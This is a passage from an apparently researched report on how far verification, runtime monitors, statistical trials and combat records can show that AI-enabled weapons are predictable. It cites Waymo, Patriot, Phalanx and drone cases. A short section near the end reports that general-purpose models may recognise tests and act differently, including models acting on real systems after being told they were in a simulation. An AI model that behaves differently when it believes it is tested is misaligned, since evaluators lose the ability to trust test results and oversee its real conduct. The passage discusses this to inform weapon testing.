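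How hard a network is to verify depends on the range of inputs the proof must cover as well as on the network's size, so there is no single largest network that tools can verify. A tool may be able to prove that changing a few pixels in one photograph cannot alter a large network's answer, yet run out of time on a much smaller network if the proof has to cover a wide range of inputs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) takes two methods that developers use to spread very large models across many processors and applies them to verification. But the largest general-purpose models are thousands of times bigger than VGG-16. In October 2026, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* still described complete verification of realistic systems with learned components as out of reach, and recommended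 runtime monitors as a practical complement.

As AI becomes more capable and controllers get bigger, a proof about the controller itself usually gets harder and has to be redone after each update. The controller's size doesn't affect a proof about the monitor.

Verifying a recogniser is also difficult because nobody can write a formula for every possible image of a tank, including tanks covered in snow or fitted with metal cages, and faster computers will not change that. An engineer can describe every image that differs from a given photograph of a tank by no more than a small change in each pixel, but a commander could not use a proof about those images to predict how the recogniser will classify a tank covered in snow or fitted with a cage.

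### AI that writes proofs

Better AI can also reduce the work needed for assurance. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal verification company, in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Such work has usually taken experts years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

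The libraries came from a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs. Each test enters the library through a small program called an entry point. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved these programs exit normally, without a crash or memory error, for any input under 64 megabytes. Testing could not cover all those inputs. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

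A separate program checks every step of these proofs, so people can rely on them without trusting Claude. An AI can therefore produce a dependable proof by methods that people don't follow. Weapon developers could use the same approach to prove that a runtime monitor's code implements its rules correctly. That would help with one weakness of runtime monitors, the need to check the monitor itself.

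The proofs cover ordinary software rather than neural networks, and they apply to a model of one type of processor and operating system. They also show only that the software meets its specification, so a program proven not to crash can still give the wrong answer. In *The proof is in the spec*, a post for a company that sells verification services, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part will be deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Hobbs and colleagues had already quoted a description of specification as arguably the biggest bottleneck in assuring autonomous systems.

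The specification for a geofence is short. The drone must stay inside an area defined by a list of coordinates, given stated limits on its position error and braking. A specification of whom the drone may attack is much harder to write.

### Rules with no agreed measurement

A runtime monitor can check limits on area, duration, number of attacks, speed and radar signals because these can all be measured, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a person is a lawful target.

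A person carrying a rifle may be a soldier, a farmer guarding sheep, or a fighter who is about to surrender, so the rifle alone does not establish the person's legal status. Two people with the same clothes, weapon and movements may differ in legal status because of what they did earlier or intend to do next.

The best-known attempt to build such rules into a machine is the ethical governor, which the American roboticist Ronald Arkin developed in research for the US Army and described in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. The governor, named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed, sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out.

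The governor first checks the proposed attack against prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and obligations, which come from the mission's orders. The attack can go ahead only if it breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. The governor then estimates the harm to civilians and their property from each available weapon and firing position. It searches for the option that achieves the aim with the least harm, and blocks the attack if the harm would be too great relative to the target's military value.

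Arkin and colleagues tested the governor in simulation. In one scenario, based on a real event in Afghanistan, the governor stopped a drone from attacking fighters who had gathered in a cemetery for a funeral. Like Heller, Arkin argues that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, partly because a robot does not need to protect itself and can hold its fire when the situation is unclear.

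The British computer scientist Noel Sharkey, a prominent critic, objects that the governor can only apply its rules to what the robot's sensors and recognition software report. If the software identifies a farmer as a fighter, the governor will apply the rules for fighters. Sharkey also argues that programmers have no adequate definition of a civilian to turn into code. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines civilians as people who are not combatants. The governor's last step has a similar gap, because there is no agreed scale for weighing civilian deaths against military gains.

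The cemetery scenario contains both kinds of rule. A cemetery has a fixed location, so a monitor can protect it with a geofence that holds whatever AI controls the drone. A rule to attack only fighters depends on the recogniser. When the army installs a new recogniser, the governor will make different decisions under the same rules, and engineers will have to assess the whole system again. The governor then loses the main advantage of a runtime monitor, a guarantee that survives upgrades.

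Adding a second recogniser to check the first would help only if the two made different mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which extends the Simplex design to perception, warns that copies of a learned component can share design faults, and recommends combining different algorithms or types of sensor. An infrared camera might catch errors that an ordinary camera misses. But neither camera could measure whether a man with a rifle was a fighter, even if both showed him clearly.

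Armies can avoid some of this difficulty by giving the monitor a narrower rule. A commander might allow attacks only on radars emitting a particular signal, within a particular hour, in an area already checked for civilians. A monitor can enforce all of those conditions. But the commander still has to judge that any target meeting them will be lawful, and that judgement can go out of date. If the radar's crew surrender but leave the transmitter running, the radar still meets every condition.

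## What testing can establish, and the comparison with driverless cars

A runtime monitor can keep a drone inside its permitted area, but neither the monitor nor a formal proof gives the commander an estimate of how often the drone will mistake a tractor for a tank. The usual way to get one is to run trials and count the mistakes. Showing that a serious mistake is rare takes a surprisingly large number of trials, and the result holds only for the software and conditions tested.

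### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a weapon has an unknown chance p of making a wrongful attack in each trial, and the outcome of one trial does not affect another. The chance of n trials in a row without a wrongful attack is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a long clean run would be very unlikely, so a clean run is evidence that p is small. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would make the clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot reject is the 95% upper bound, which satisfies:

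(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that a weapon makes fewer than one wrongful attack in 10,000 trials, they need about 30,000 trials without one. At 20 trials a day, that would take more than four years. Even if all 27 of the X-62A's intercepts in early 2026 were flawless, testers could rule out only failure rates above about 11%.

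Any failure raises the number of trials required. With one failure in n trials, the bound becomes about 4.7/n, so the same claim would need about 47,000 trials. If testers fix the fault, they must restart the count, because the earlier trials were of a different version.

Better AI makes this problem worse in one respect, because a lower error rate takes more trials to demonstrate. Testers need 3,000 trials without an error to show that a recogniser errs less than once in 1,000 cases. Even if its successor really errs less than once in 10,000, the army has to pay for 30,000 such trials to show it.

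What the result shows also depends on what counts as a trial. If each trial is one vehicle for the recogniser to classify, 30,000 clean trials are still consistent with an error rate of one vehicle in 10,000. At that rate, a munition that examines 1,000 vehicles on each mission could make a mistake on nearly one mission in ten.

### Why war strains the assumptions

The 3/n rule assumes that trials are independent and that they resemble actual use.

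Trials may not be independent even on a well-run test range. Testers might collect 30,000 trials by flying 300 missions and recording 100 vehicles on each. If low sun or a dirty lens affects every recording from a mission in the same way, the testers have closer to 300 independent trials than 30,000, and the upper bound is about 1% instead of 0.01%. The problem is worse in war, because munitions launched together share the same software and weather, and an enemy who finds a disguise that works will use it again.

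Resemblance is harder to secure. Let q be the share of a weapon's uses that take place in conditions the testers never tried. The overall failure rate is:

overall rate = (1 − q) × rate in tested conditions + q × rate in untested conditions

Suppose a weapon fails once in 10,000 uses in tested conditions, and 1% of its uses are in untested conditions. Failures in tested conditions then add about 0.01% to the overall failure rate. Nobody has measured the failure rate in untested conditions, so in the worst case it is 100%, and the overall rate could be about 1%, a hundred times the tested rate. More trials in the tested conditions could not lower this worst case below 1%. Tight operating limits keep the share of uses in untested conditions small, but the enemy can raise it on purpose, for example by fitting cages to its tanks.

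Testers can easily run tens of thousands of trials in simulation, but a simulator contains only the conditions that its programmers put in. Tests can also measure the wrong thing. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warned that technical measures of an AI system's performance may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. For example, an image recogniser could score well on stored photographs but do badly on a vibrating drone with a cheap camera.

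### What survives a software update

After developers update a weapon's software, earlier trials are evidence only about the old version. Retraining is especially difficult to account for because it can change all of a model's parameters at once. For example, adding pictures of snow-covered tanks to the training data may also change how the model scores tractors.

The army does not have to discard everything. Tests of the engine, the warhead and the runtime monitor remain valid if the update leaves those parts and their connections alone. For a recogniser, testers can also run the old and new versions on the same stored images. Wherever both versions give the same answer, the new one is right or wrong exactly where the old one was. Any new mistake must therefore be among the images on which they disagree:

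new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of disagreement

If the old and new versions agree on all of 30,000 representative images, their rate of disagreement is probably below one in 10,000. If trials also put the old version's failure rate below one in 10,000, we can be at least 90% confident that the new version's failure rate is below two in 10,000. This confidence is lower than for each separate bound because either could be wrong. Usually the versions will disagree on some images, because updates are meant to change some answers. If they disagree on 60, people need to examine only those 60.

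This method works much less well for a planner, because a planner's actions determine what its sensors record next. If the old version turned left at a river and the new one turns right, the recording of the old flight has no pictures of what lies to the right, so testers need a simulator or another flight. Partial retesting can therefore preserve much of what an army knows about a recogniser, but less about a planner.

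Stored images also become less useful for testing as developers learn which ones the weapon gets wrong, because they can adjust the model to pass those cases without improving it elsewhere. Testers can guard against this by keeping some images secret from the developers.

### How the US military tests weapons with AI

The US armed forces adopted this defence in rules that took effect in December 2024. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing, which examines whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. Developers and testers share one set of test data. Testers must also keep an independent set that developers never see and that shares no examples with the other sets. This independent set must include unfamiliar cases as well as ones that resemble the training data.

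The manual requires testers to measure how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including outside the conditions it was designed for. They must also check whether users notice unexpected behaviour and can react in time. Tests of how well a system survives attack must include attempts to deceive its AI and corrupt its data.

Testing is supposed to continue after a weapon enters service. Programme managers must set criteria that trigger new tests, and test plans must state when models are retrained and what retesting follows. Testers must also support ways to return to an earlier version if a new one causes problems. The manual warns that training a model several times on the same data can produce different models.

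However, the manual's procedures do not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The department planned to add procedures for both once suitable test methods had matured. The manual therefore suits a recogniser trained on labelled images much better than a weapon that uses a general-purpose model to plan. For earlier tests, during development, the department issued a *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February 2025 and a *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025) for autonomous systems that September.

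In May 2025, the Pentagon cut the staff of the office that oversees operational testing. In the memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that affected the rapid deployment of weapons. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), the order reduced the office from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader.

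Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), later examined the effects of the reorganisation in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

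DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a revision of the autonomous weapons directive and required annual reviews to keep up with AI. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quoted one stated aim, to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing.

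Some requirements may be unnecessary, and annual reviews could help rules keep pace with the technology. But faster updates create more versions to test, and the independent office that checks the tests now has about half the civilian posts it had in early 2025. As a result, an army that updates a weapon every month may know less about the current version than about the first.

### Waymo's crash record

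Armies rarely publish how their weapons perform, so the engineer Missy Cummings looked to driverless cars in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026). These cars also use AI to act in public places where a mistake can kill. US companies must report crashes involving their driverless cars to a federal regulator. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has the largest record.

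Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes that caused a serious injury or death were 95% less frequent. These counts include crashes that were another driver's fault.

Waymo's cars had no serious crashes in three cities, so the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the true rate in each.

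| City | Driverless miles | Upper bound on serious crashes per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers do, but the Atlanta figures are not, because a fleet slightly worse than human drivers could also have gone 8.6 million miles without a serious crash. Few weapons will ever build up even the equivalent of Atlanta's record.

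An outside study supports Waymo's main finding. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the results are evidence only about Waymo's cars.

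The comparison has other limits. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and the cities in the data have little snow. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, said that constant changes to the software make it difficult to draw firm conclusions from miles that earlier versions drove (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo's long record is good evidence that its process for developing and releasing software has worked so far, but weaker evidence about the safety of its latest version.

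### The freeway suspension

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. The company said nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing.

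California had already restricted the freeway service in May after similar incidents. Waymo made changes and gradually brought the rides back from late July, but Sataua reports that its cars kept entering construction zones. Although the problem was known by November, the fix's failure was unexpected.

These events are compatible with the 82% reduction in injury crashes. Closures are a small part of driving, so mistakes there barely affect an average over hundreds of millions of miles, and mistakes that cause no collision do not affect a crash rate. Waymo's figures would probably have given a roughly correct estimate of the risk of an ordinary city trip, but no one could have used them to predict that a car would drive into a closed lane.

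The three cars near Burlingame also show why errors may not be independent. They were presumably running the same software, and they made the same mistake in the same place on the same day. Anyone who treated the three mistakes as independent would underestimate the chance of a fourth car making the same one.

A weapon could have an equally good average and a similar blind spot. It might strike valid targets in 999 out of 1,000 attacks but make most of its mistakes when soldiers try to surrender.

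California narrowed the operating limits of Waymo's cars to the roads on which they had a good record. The cars stayed on city streets, where they continued to provide more than half a million rides a week. An army could respond to a newly discovered failure in the same way if it found out about the failure in time and could describe the conditions to avoid. A limit that kept autonomous weapons away from places where soldiers might surrender would be harder to enforce than one that kept cars off freeways.

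### Will weapons fail as self-driving cars do?

Cummings, a professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues that weapons with AI will share the failures of self-driving cars. She analysed crashes in California in 2023 and sorted them into four types. In 50% of them, another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind after it braked, possibly for an obstacle that did not exist. Another 33% followed unexpected actions by other road users. In 10% the car missed an object, and in 7% it saw the situation correctly but chose a bad course of action.

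Developers of driverless cars had expected the cars to miss objects and plan badly. According to Cummings, two other types of failure, which were more common, appeared only when the cars drove on real roads. She concludes that weapon developers who rely entirely on simulation may never discover some of the ways their weapons fail.

Cummings's main example is an accident in San Francisco in October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a self-driving car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, and she fell underneath it. It had no sensors to detect her there, so it drove towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. A human driver who had just hit someone would probably have stopped there. Cummings attributes the mistake to a general weakness of neural networks, which match patterns from their training but perform badly in situations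 unlike those they were trained on.

Waymo's later record weakens part of this case. Cummings's percentages give each type's share of crashes, not how often crashes happen. Waymo's cars had 88 rear-end collisions that caused injury, where human drivers would have had about 169 over the same distance. These collisions make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 17% of those expected from human drivers, because other types fell even further. Crashes at intersections dropped from an expected 404 to 15.

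The cars also seem to cope better with other people than the Cruise accident might suggest. They had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, even though pedestrians often behave unpredictably. A system can therefore have the weaknesses Cummings describes and still cause much less harm than people do.

Other evidence supports Cummings. The cars that entered construction closures had trouble with an unusual road layout, and the problem persisted after Waymo tried to correct it. She also cites a recall of Waymo's software after its cars repeatedly drove around stopped school buses. Nobody was injured, so that behaviour would not appear in the injury statistics either.

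Cummings also objects that nobody operates a truly self-driving car, because remote staff help the vehicles when they run into difficulty. She concludes that claims that AI drives better than people are false. This goes too far as a criticism of the crash figures, since a remote worker is unlikely to react in time to stop a car hitting a child who runs into the road. But the reliance on remote help matters when people apply the driving record to weapons, because a car in difficulty can stop and wait for help, whereas a munition may be out of radio contact and moving too fast for anyone to intervene.

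Cummings calls generative AI "highly unsuitable" for weapons because it invents facts, makes mathematical errors, reasons poorly about space and cannot reliably check its own work. The studies she cites date from 2020 to 2024, and models have improved greatly since. In one of those studies, models were only 53% accurate on spatial tasks. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, the best model of late 2026 averaged 97.8% on easy questions that included arithmetic and spatial relations.

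Her conclusion may still be right for now. Even that model's error rate was more than 200 times one in 10,000, and the Pentagon's manual had no operational test procedures for generative AI. The better objection to using these models in weapons is that nobody has shown how to test them well enough, which could change.

Cummings wants governments to build physical test ranges, share their results and certify weapons before use. She does not want a ban, because much of the same AI has civilian uses. Developers could not run 30,000 trials of every new version on a physical range, but they could discover kinds of failure that nobody had thought to simulate. They could then add those cases to a simulator and measure how often they recur.

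### When a model treats a test differently

A general-purpose model may reason about whether its situation is real, which creates a problem for trials that a simple recogniser does not. Some recent models show more signs of recognising a test than earlier ones did. In 2026, Anthropic's models acted on real computer systems after testers told them they were in a simulation.

Both kinds of behaviour weaken the assumption that trials resemble use. A planner that detects a test might follow its rules more carefully than it would in combat, and one that misclassifies combat as a test might take risks as if nobody could be hurt. In either case, the planner could complete 30,000 clean trials and still behave differently when the army uses it.

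An army could reduce the gap by flying the planner over a real battlefield without a warhead and recording what it would have attacked, so that its mistakes would be harmless. But the planner would have to be unable to detect that it was unarmed, and each flight would still count as only one trial.

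## The record of weapons already in use

Weapons in service have already operated in conditions that testers struggle to reproduce, such as heavy jamming and exhausted crews. The oldest follow a few written rules and the newest recognise targets with trained models, so comparing their records gives a rough idea of what changes as the software becomes more complex.

### The Phalanx gun

US warships have carried the Phalanx gun since 1980 as a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode, its computer uses radar to check whether an object is approaching, whether it could still hit the ship and whether its speed is within set bounds. If all three are true, the gun fires. The computer does not check whether the object is friendly, so the crew have to keep friendly aircraft away or switch automatic mode off.

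The Phalanx gun has had several accidents. During a 1989 exercise, the Phalanx on the USS El Paso shot down a target drone and then fired at it again as it fell. Some rounds hit the bridge of the USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer. In the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar, to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. A nearby frigate's Phalanx fired at the chaff, and four rounds struck the Missouri. In 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected safely, and investigators blamed an officer who had ordered the gun to fire too soon.

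The gun seems to have followed its rules in all three accidents. Someone who knew those rules and the position of every ship and aircraft could have foreseen each one, but the crews did not have the whole scene in mind. The Iwo Jima accident also shows that limiting what a gun may aim at does not protect whatever is behind the target.

Keeping the gun switched off is also dangerous. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the USS Stark and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx was on standby. Known successes in combat are rare, though in January 2024 the USS Gravely's Phalanx shot down a missile from Yemen about a mile from the ship. The gun's long service is good evidence that simple rules can work safely in a narrow setting, but the gun has rarely had to distinguish a real attack from something else.

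CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) claims that American weapons with autonomous functions have proved reliable and safe in combat over eight decades. But most of its combat examples are weapons such as homing torpedoes, which attack a target or group of targets that a person has chosen. Weapons that search for their own targets have been used much less in combat. The CAPTOR seabed mine was designed to attack Soviet submarines in a war that never happened, and the Navy retired an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile without using it in combat.

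The Pentagon never fielded a third such weapon, LOCAAS, which could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It had passed its tests, but leaders feared that it would attack the wrong targets, especially as the search grew wider or longer. American combat experience with autonomous weapons therefore comes mainly from air defence systems, and the Patriot's failures are the best documented.

### How Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft

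Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to operate at the edge of space in a nuclear war, whereas Patriot operates lower down, where the sky is crowded and objects are harder to identify. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but changed its approach in 1991 because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step.

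The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the board judged eight of these engagements certain successes and the ninth a probable success. But Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

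In the first case, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the crew had less than ten seconds to decide. A British inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for such missiles were very broad, and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.

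Commanders then ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready, which was supposed to give people time to double-check.

Ten days after the first accident, the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false report to electromagnetic interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare for a possible shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the Patriot missile neared the supposed target, it turned on its seeker, detected a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it. Earlier official accounts describe the jet itself as misclassified.

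American batteries hit friendly aircraft in two of their 11 engagements, or 18%. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down only about one friendly aircraft per 20,500 sorties. The two rates differ so much because friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. By the 3/n rule, testers would have needed about 61,500 sorties without a mistake to show beforehand that the rate was below one in 20,500.

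### Official findings and earlier warnings

The Defense Science Board found three main weaknesses. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries exchanged too little information with other air defences. The batteries' largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

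Patriot's failures in the 2003 war should not have come as a surprise. CBS News reported that the system had repeatedly targeted friendly planes on the test range before the war. Hawley had written a paper in 1992 on the dangers of automating air defence, and a member of the Army's investigating team told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong.

Hawley says that specialists in his field can predict very well what kinds of error people will make with automated systems, but not when or how often. Aggregate predictability requires a rate, so this knowledge falls short of it. A commander in March 2003 could have known that Patriot might mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, but not whether to expect none or ten such mistakes in the coming month.

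### Trust in automation

Patriot crews could have stopped both shots but did not, largely because the Army had taught them to rely on the system. Hawley quotes this description of the unit culture: "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Training consisted mostly of fixed drills, and inexperienced soldiers often filled key positions. Some of the trust came from Patriot's supposed success in the 1991 Gulf War, although CBS News reported that the Pentagon admitted ten years later that the system had not worked.

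Better training would help, but supervising a machine that is nearly always right is hard for anyone. The general who commissioned Hawley's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator who rarely intervenes loses practice and is slower to notice when something is wrong. Laurent Gisel, a lawyer at the ICRC, says in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026) that people trust automated systems more when they are tired, stressed or short of time, as soldiers often are.

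Over-trust can cancel out much of the benefit of better software. Suppose, in an invented example, that a system wrongly proposes an attack on one friendly aircraft in 10,000, and its operator catches 90% of these mistakes. One aircraft in 100,000 is then lost. Engineers cut the system's error rate to one in 100,000, but the operator now sees mistakes so rarely that they come to trust the system and catch only 20% of them. The loss rate falls from 1 to 0.8 per 100,000. An army that assumed the operator would still catch 90% would expect it to fall to 0.1.

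After the second accident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, and they launched no more missiles during the war. The Army later revised Patriot's software, added a centre to coordinate firing decisions, and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley observed a test of the revised software in which simulated attacks on friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". Ten years later, he reported that similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

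### Iran Air Flight 655

Heller's example of human error is the USS Vincennes's shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988. The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats nearby. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded a climbing aircraft transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported a descending F-14 fighter, and the captain ordered them to fire. All 290 people aboard the airliner died. The Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led the crew to distort the data it displayed.

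CNAS blames overloaded commanders and suggests that better automation for combining the ship's data might have prevented the attack. Hawley lists it with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident as a warning to Patriot's designers, because in both cases people struggled to supervise a complex system. The case supports both readings. A computer would not have reported a climbing aircraft as descending. But the airliner was approaching a warship in combat and did not answer its radio warnings, so a weapon programmed to attack aircraft that behaved this way would also have fired.

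The crew of the Vincennes trusted their expectations over correct data, whereas the Patriot crews accepted wrong data. Advice to trust the machine more might have saved the airliner, but the Patriot crews had already received similar advice.

### Drones that follow a target a pilot has chosen

Most of the AI in Ukrainian attack drones is used for terminal guidance, which steers the drone to a target that a person has chosen. The Kyiv Independent describes how a pilot selects an object on the screen while the video link still works, and the drone keeps heading for it if jamming then cuts the link. According to the newsletter Trench Art, small short-range drones began to use terminal guidance on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026.

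The best-known figures on the effect of autonomous navigation come from CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. It reports that the technology raises a drone's success rate from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, and that one or two drones can now do a job that used to take eight or nine. These figures are roughly consistent, since a 12% success rate means about eight drones per hit and a 75% rate means fewer than two. But the study relies on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have a reason to report good results. It also notes that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius", not on an exact point.

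Even if the figures are right, they do not show that the software aims better than a pilot. Suppose jamming cuts the radio link in 80% of attacks, and a pilot hits 80% of the time with a working link and never without one. Software that hits 70% of the time with or without the link, once the pilot has chosen the target, would hit more often overall, even though the pilot is more accurate when the link works.

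| Control in the last stage | Hit rate with no jamming | Hit rate under jamming | Average hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot by radio | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Software | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Pilot by cable | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In this invented case, the software hits on average more than four times as often as a pilot using radio, although it hits less often than a pilot with a working link. Pilots can now avoid jamming without AI by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that Ukraine's National Guard uses cables on 70% of its drones, up from about a fifth. A fair test of the software would compare it with these drones on the same kinds of target.

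Pilots have been less impressed than manufacturers. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), a summary of a magazine article, reports a claimed hit rate of 80% and the doubts of a pilot named Michael, who found it especially hard to acquire targets in summer. He thought the feature would be most useful against cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads. If he is right, the hit rate depends heavily on the season and the target, so a commander could not apply a single figure everywhere.

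### Drones that choose their own targets

Reports often fail to distinguish following a target from choosing one. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* describes Russia's Lancet as a drone that identifies and attacks targets independently, but Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered “Lancet” drone* says it still relies on an operator's input. Ukrainian forces have flown over a hundred missions, according to Euromaidan Press, with software that lets a group of drones decide which one strikes first, a much smaller choice than deciding what to attack.

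The best-known claim that a weapon selected its own target comes from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces loyal to the government had used drones, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, against retreating troops in 2020. It described these weapons as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 chose its own target in that attack, or that one killed anybody, though news outlets called it the first time a machine had hunted people by itself. The manufacturer said that an operator must approve each attack. Nobody can use the case as evidence about predictability without knowing which mode the drones were in or what their users expected.

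A Russian attack in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is much better documented. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation, which relied mainly on Ukrainian officials and specialists who studied the wreckage. Operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where its software was supposed to find a target by itself, reportedly a propane tank. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded, killing three people. A computer module examined by researchers contained pictures of terrain and code listing the kinds of object to attack.

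Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. The drone may not have been fully autonomous, because people had picked the petrol station as its target. The Ukrainian drones used near Bakhmut had more freedom, since the people who launched them chose only an area. Better recognition would not have prevented the three deaths, because the Russian drone failed to steer around an obstacle. The operators' choice of target also put civilians at risk, since a successful strike on the station's propane tank could have killed many more.

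Evidence on how well such software recognises targets is also mixed. CSIS reports that it can counter decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. But in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an officer in Ukraine's drone forces says that, in battlefield tests, drones with AI regularly missed targets that pilots could see, even though developers had trained the software on plenty of footage of Russian tanks. In the same article, the founder of a German company says that its model identifies Russian vehicles with over 80% certainty, but this figure is the model's confidence rather than its measured accuracy.

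After Ukrainian drones attacked its air bases in 2025, Russia repainted aircraft and laid tyres on them, which an analyst believes was meant to confuse image-recognition software. There are no public measurements of how well this worked.

Some recent test failures involved more basic tasks. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California and that a second one ran into it while officials were dealing with a software fault. Neither boat was attacking anything. As in Zaporizhzhia, a weapon can do unexpected harm before it starts identifying targets.

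### Normal accidents

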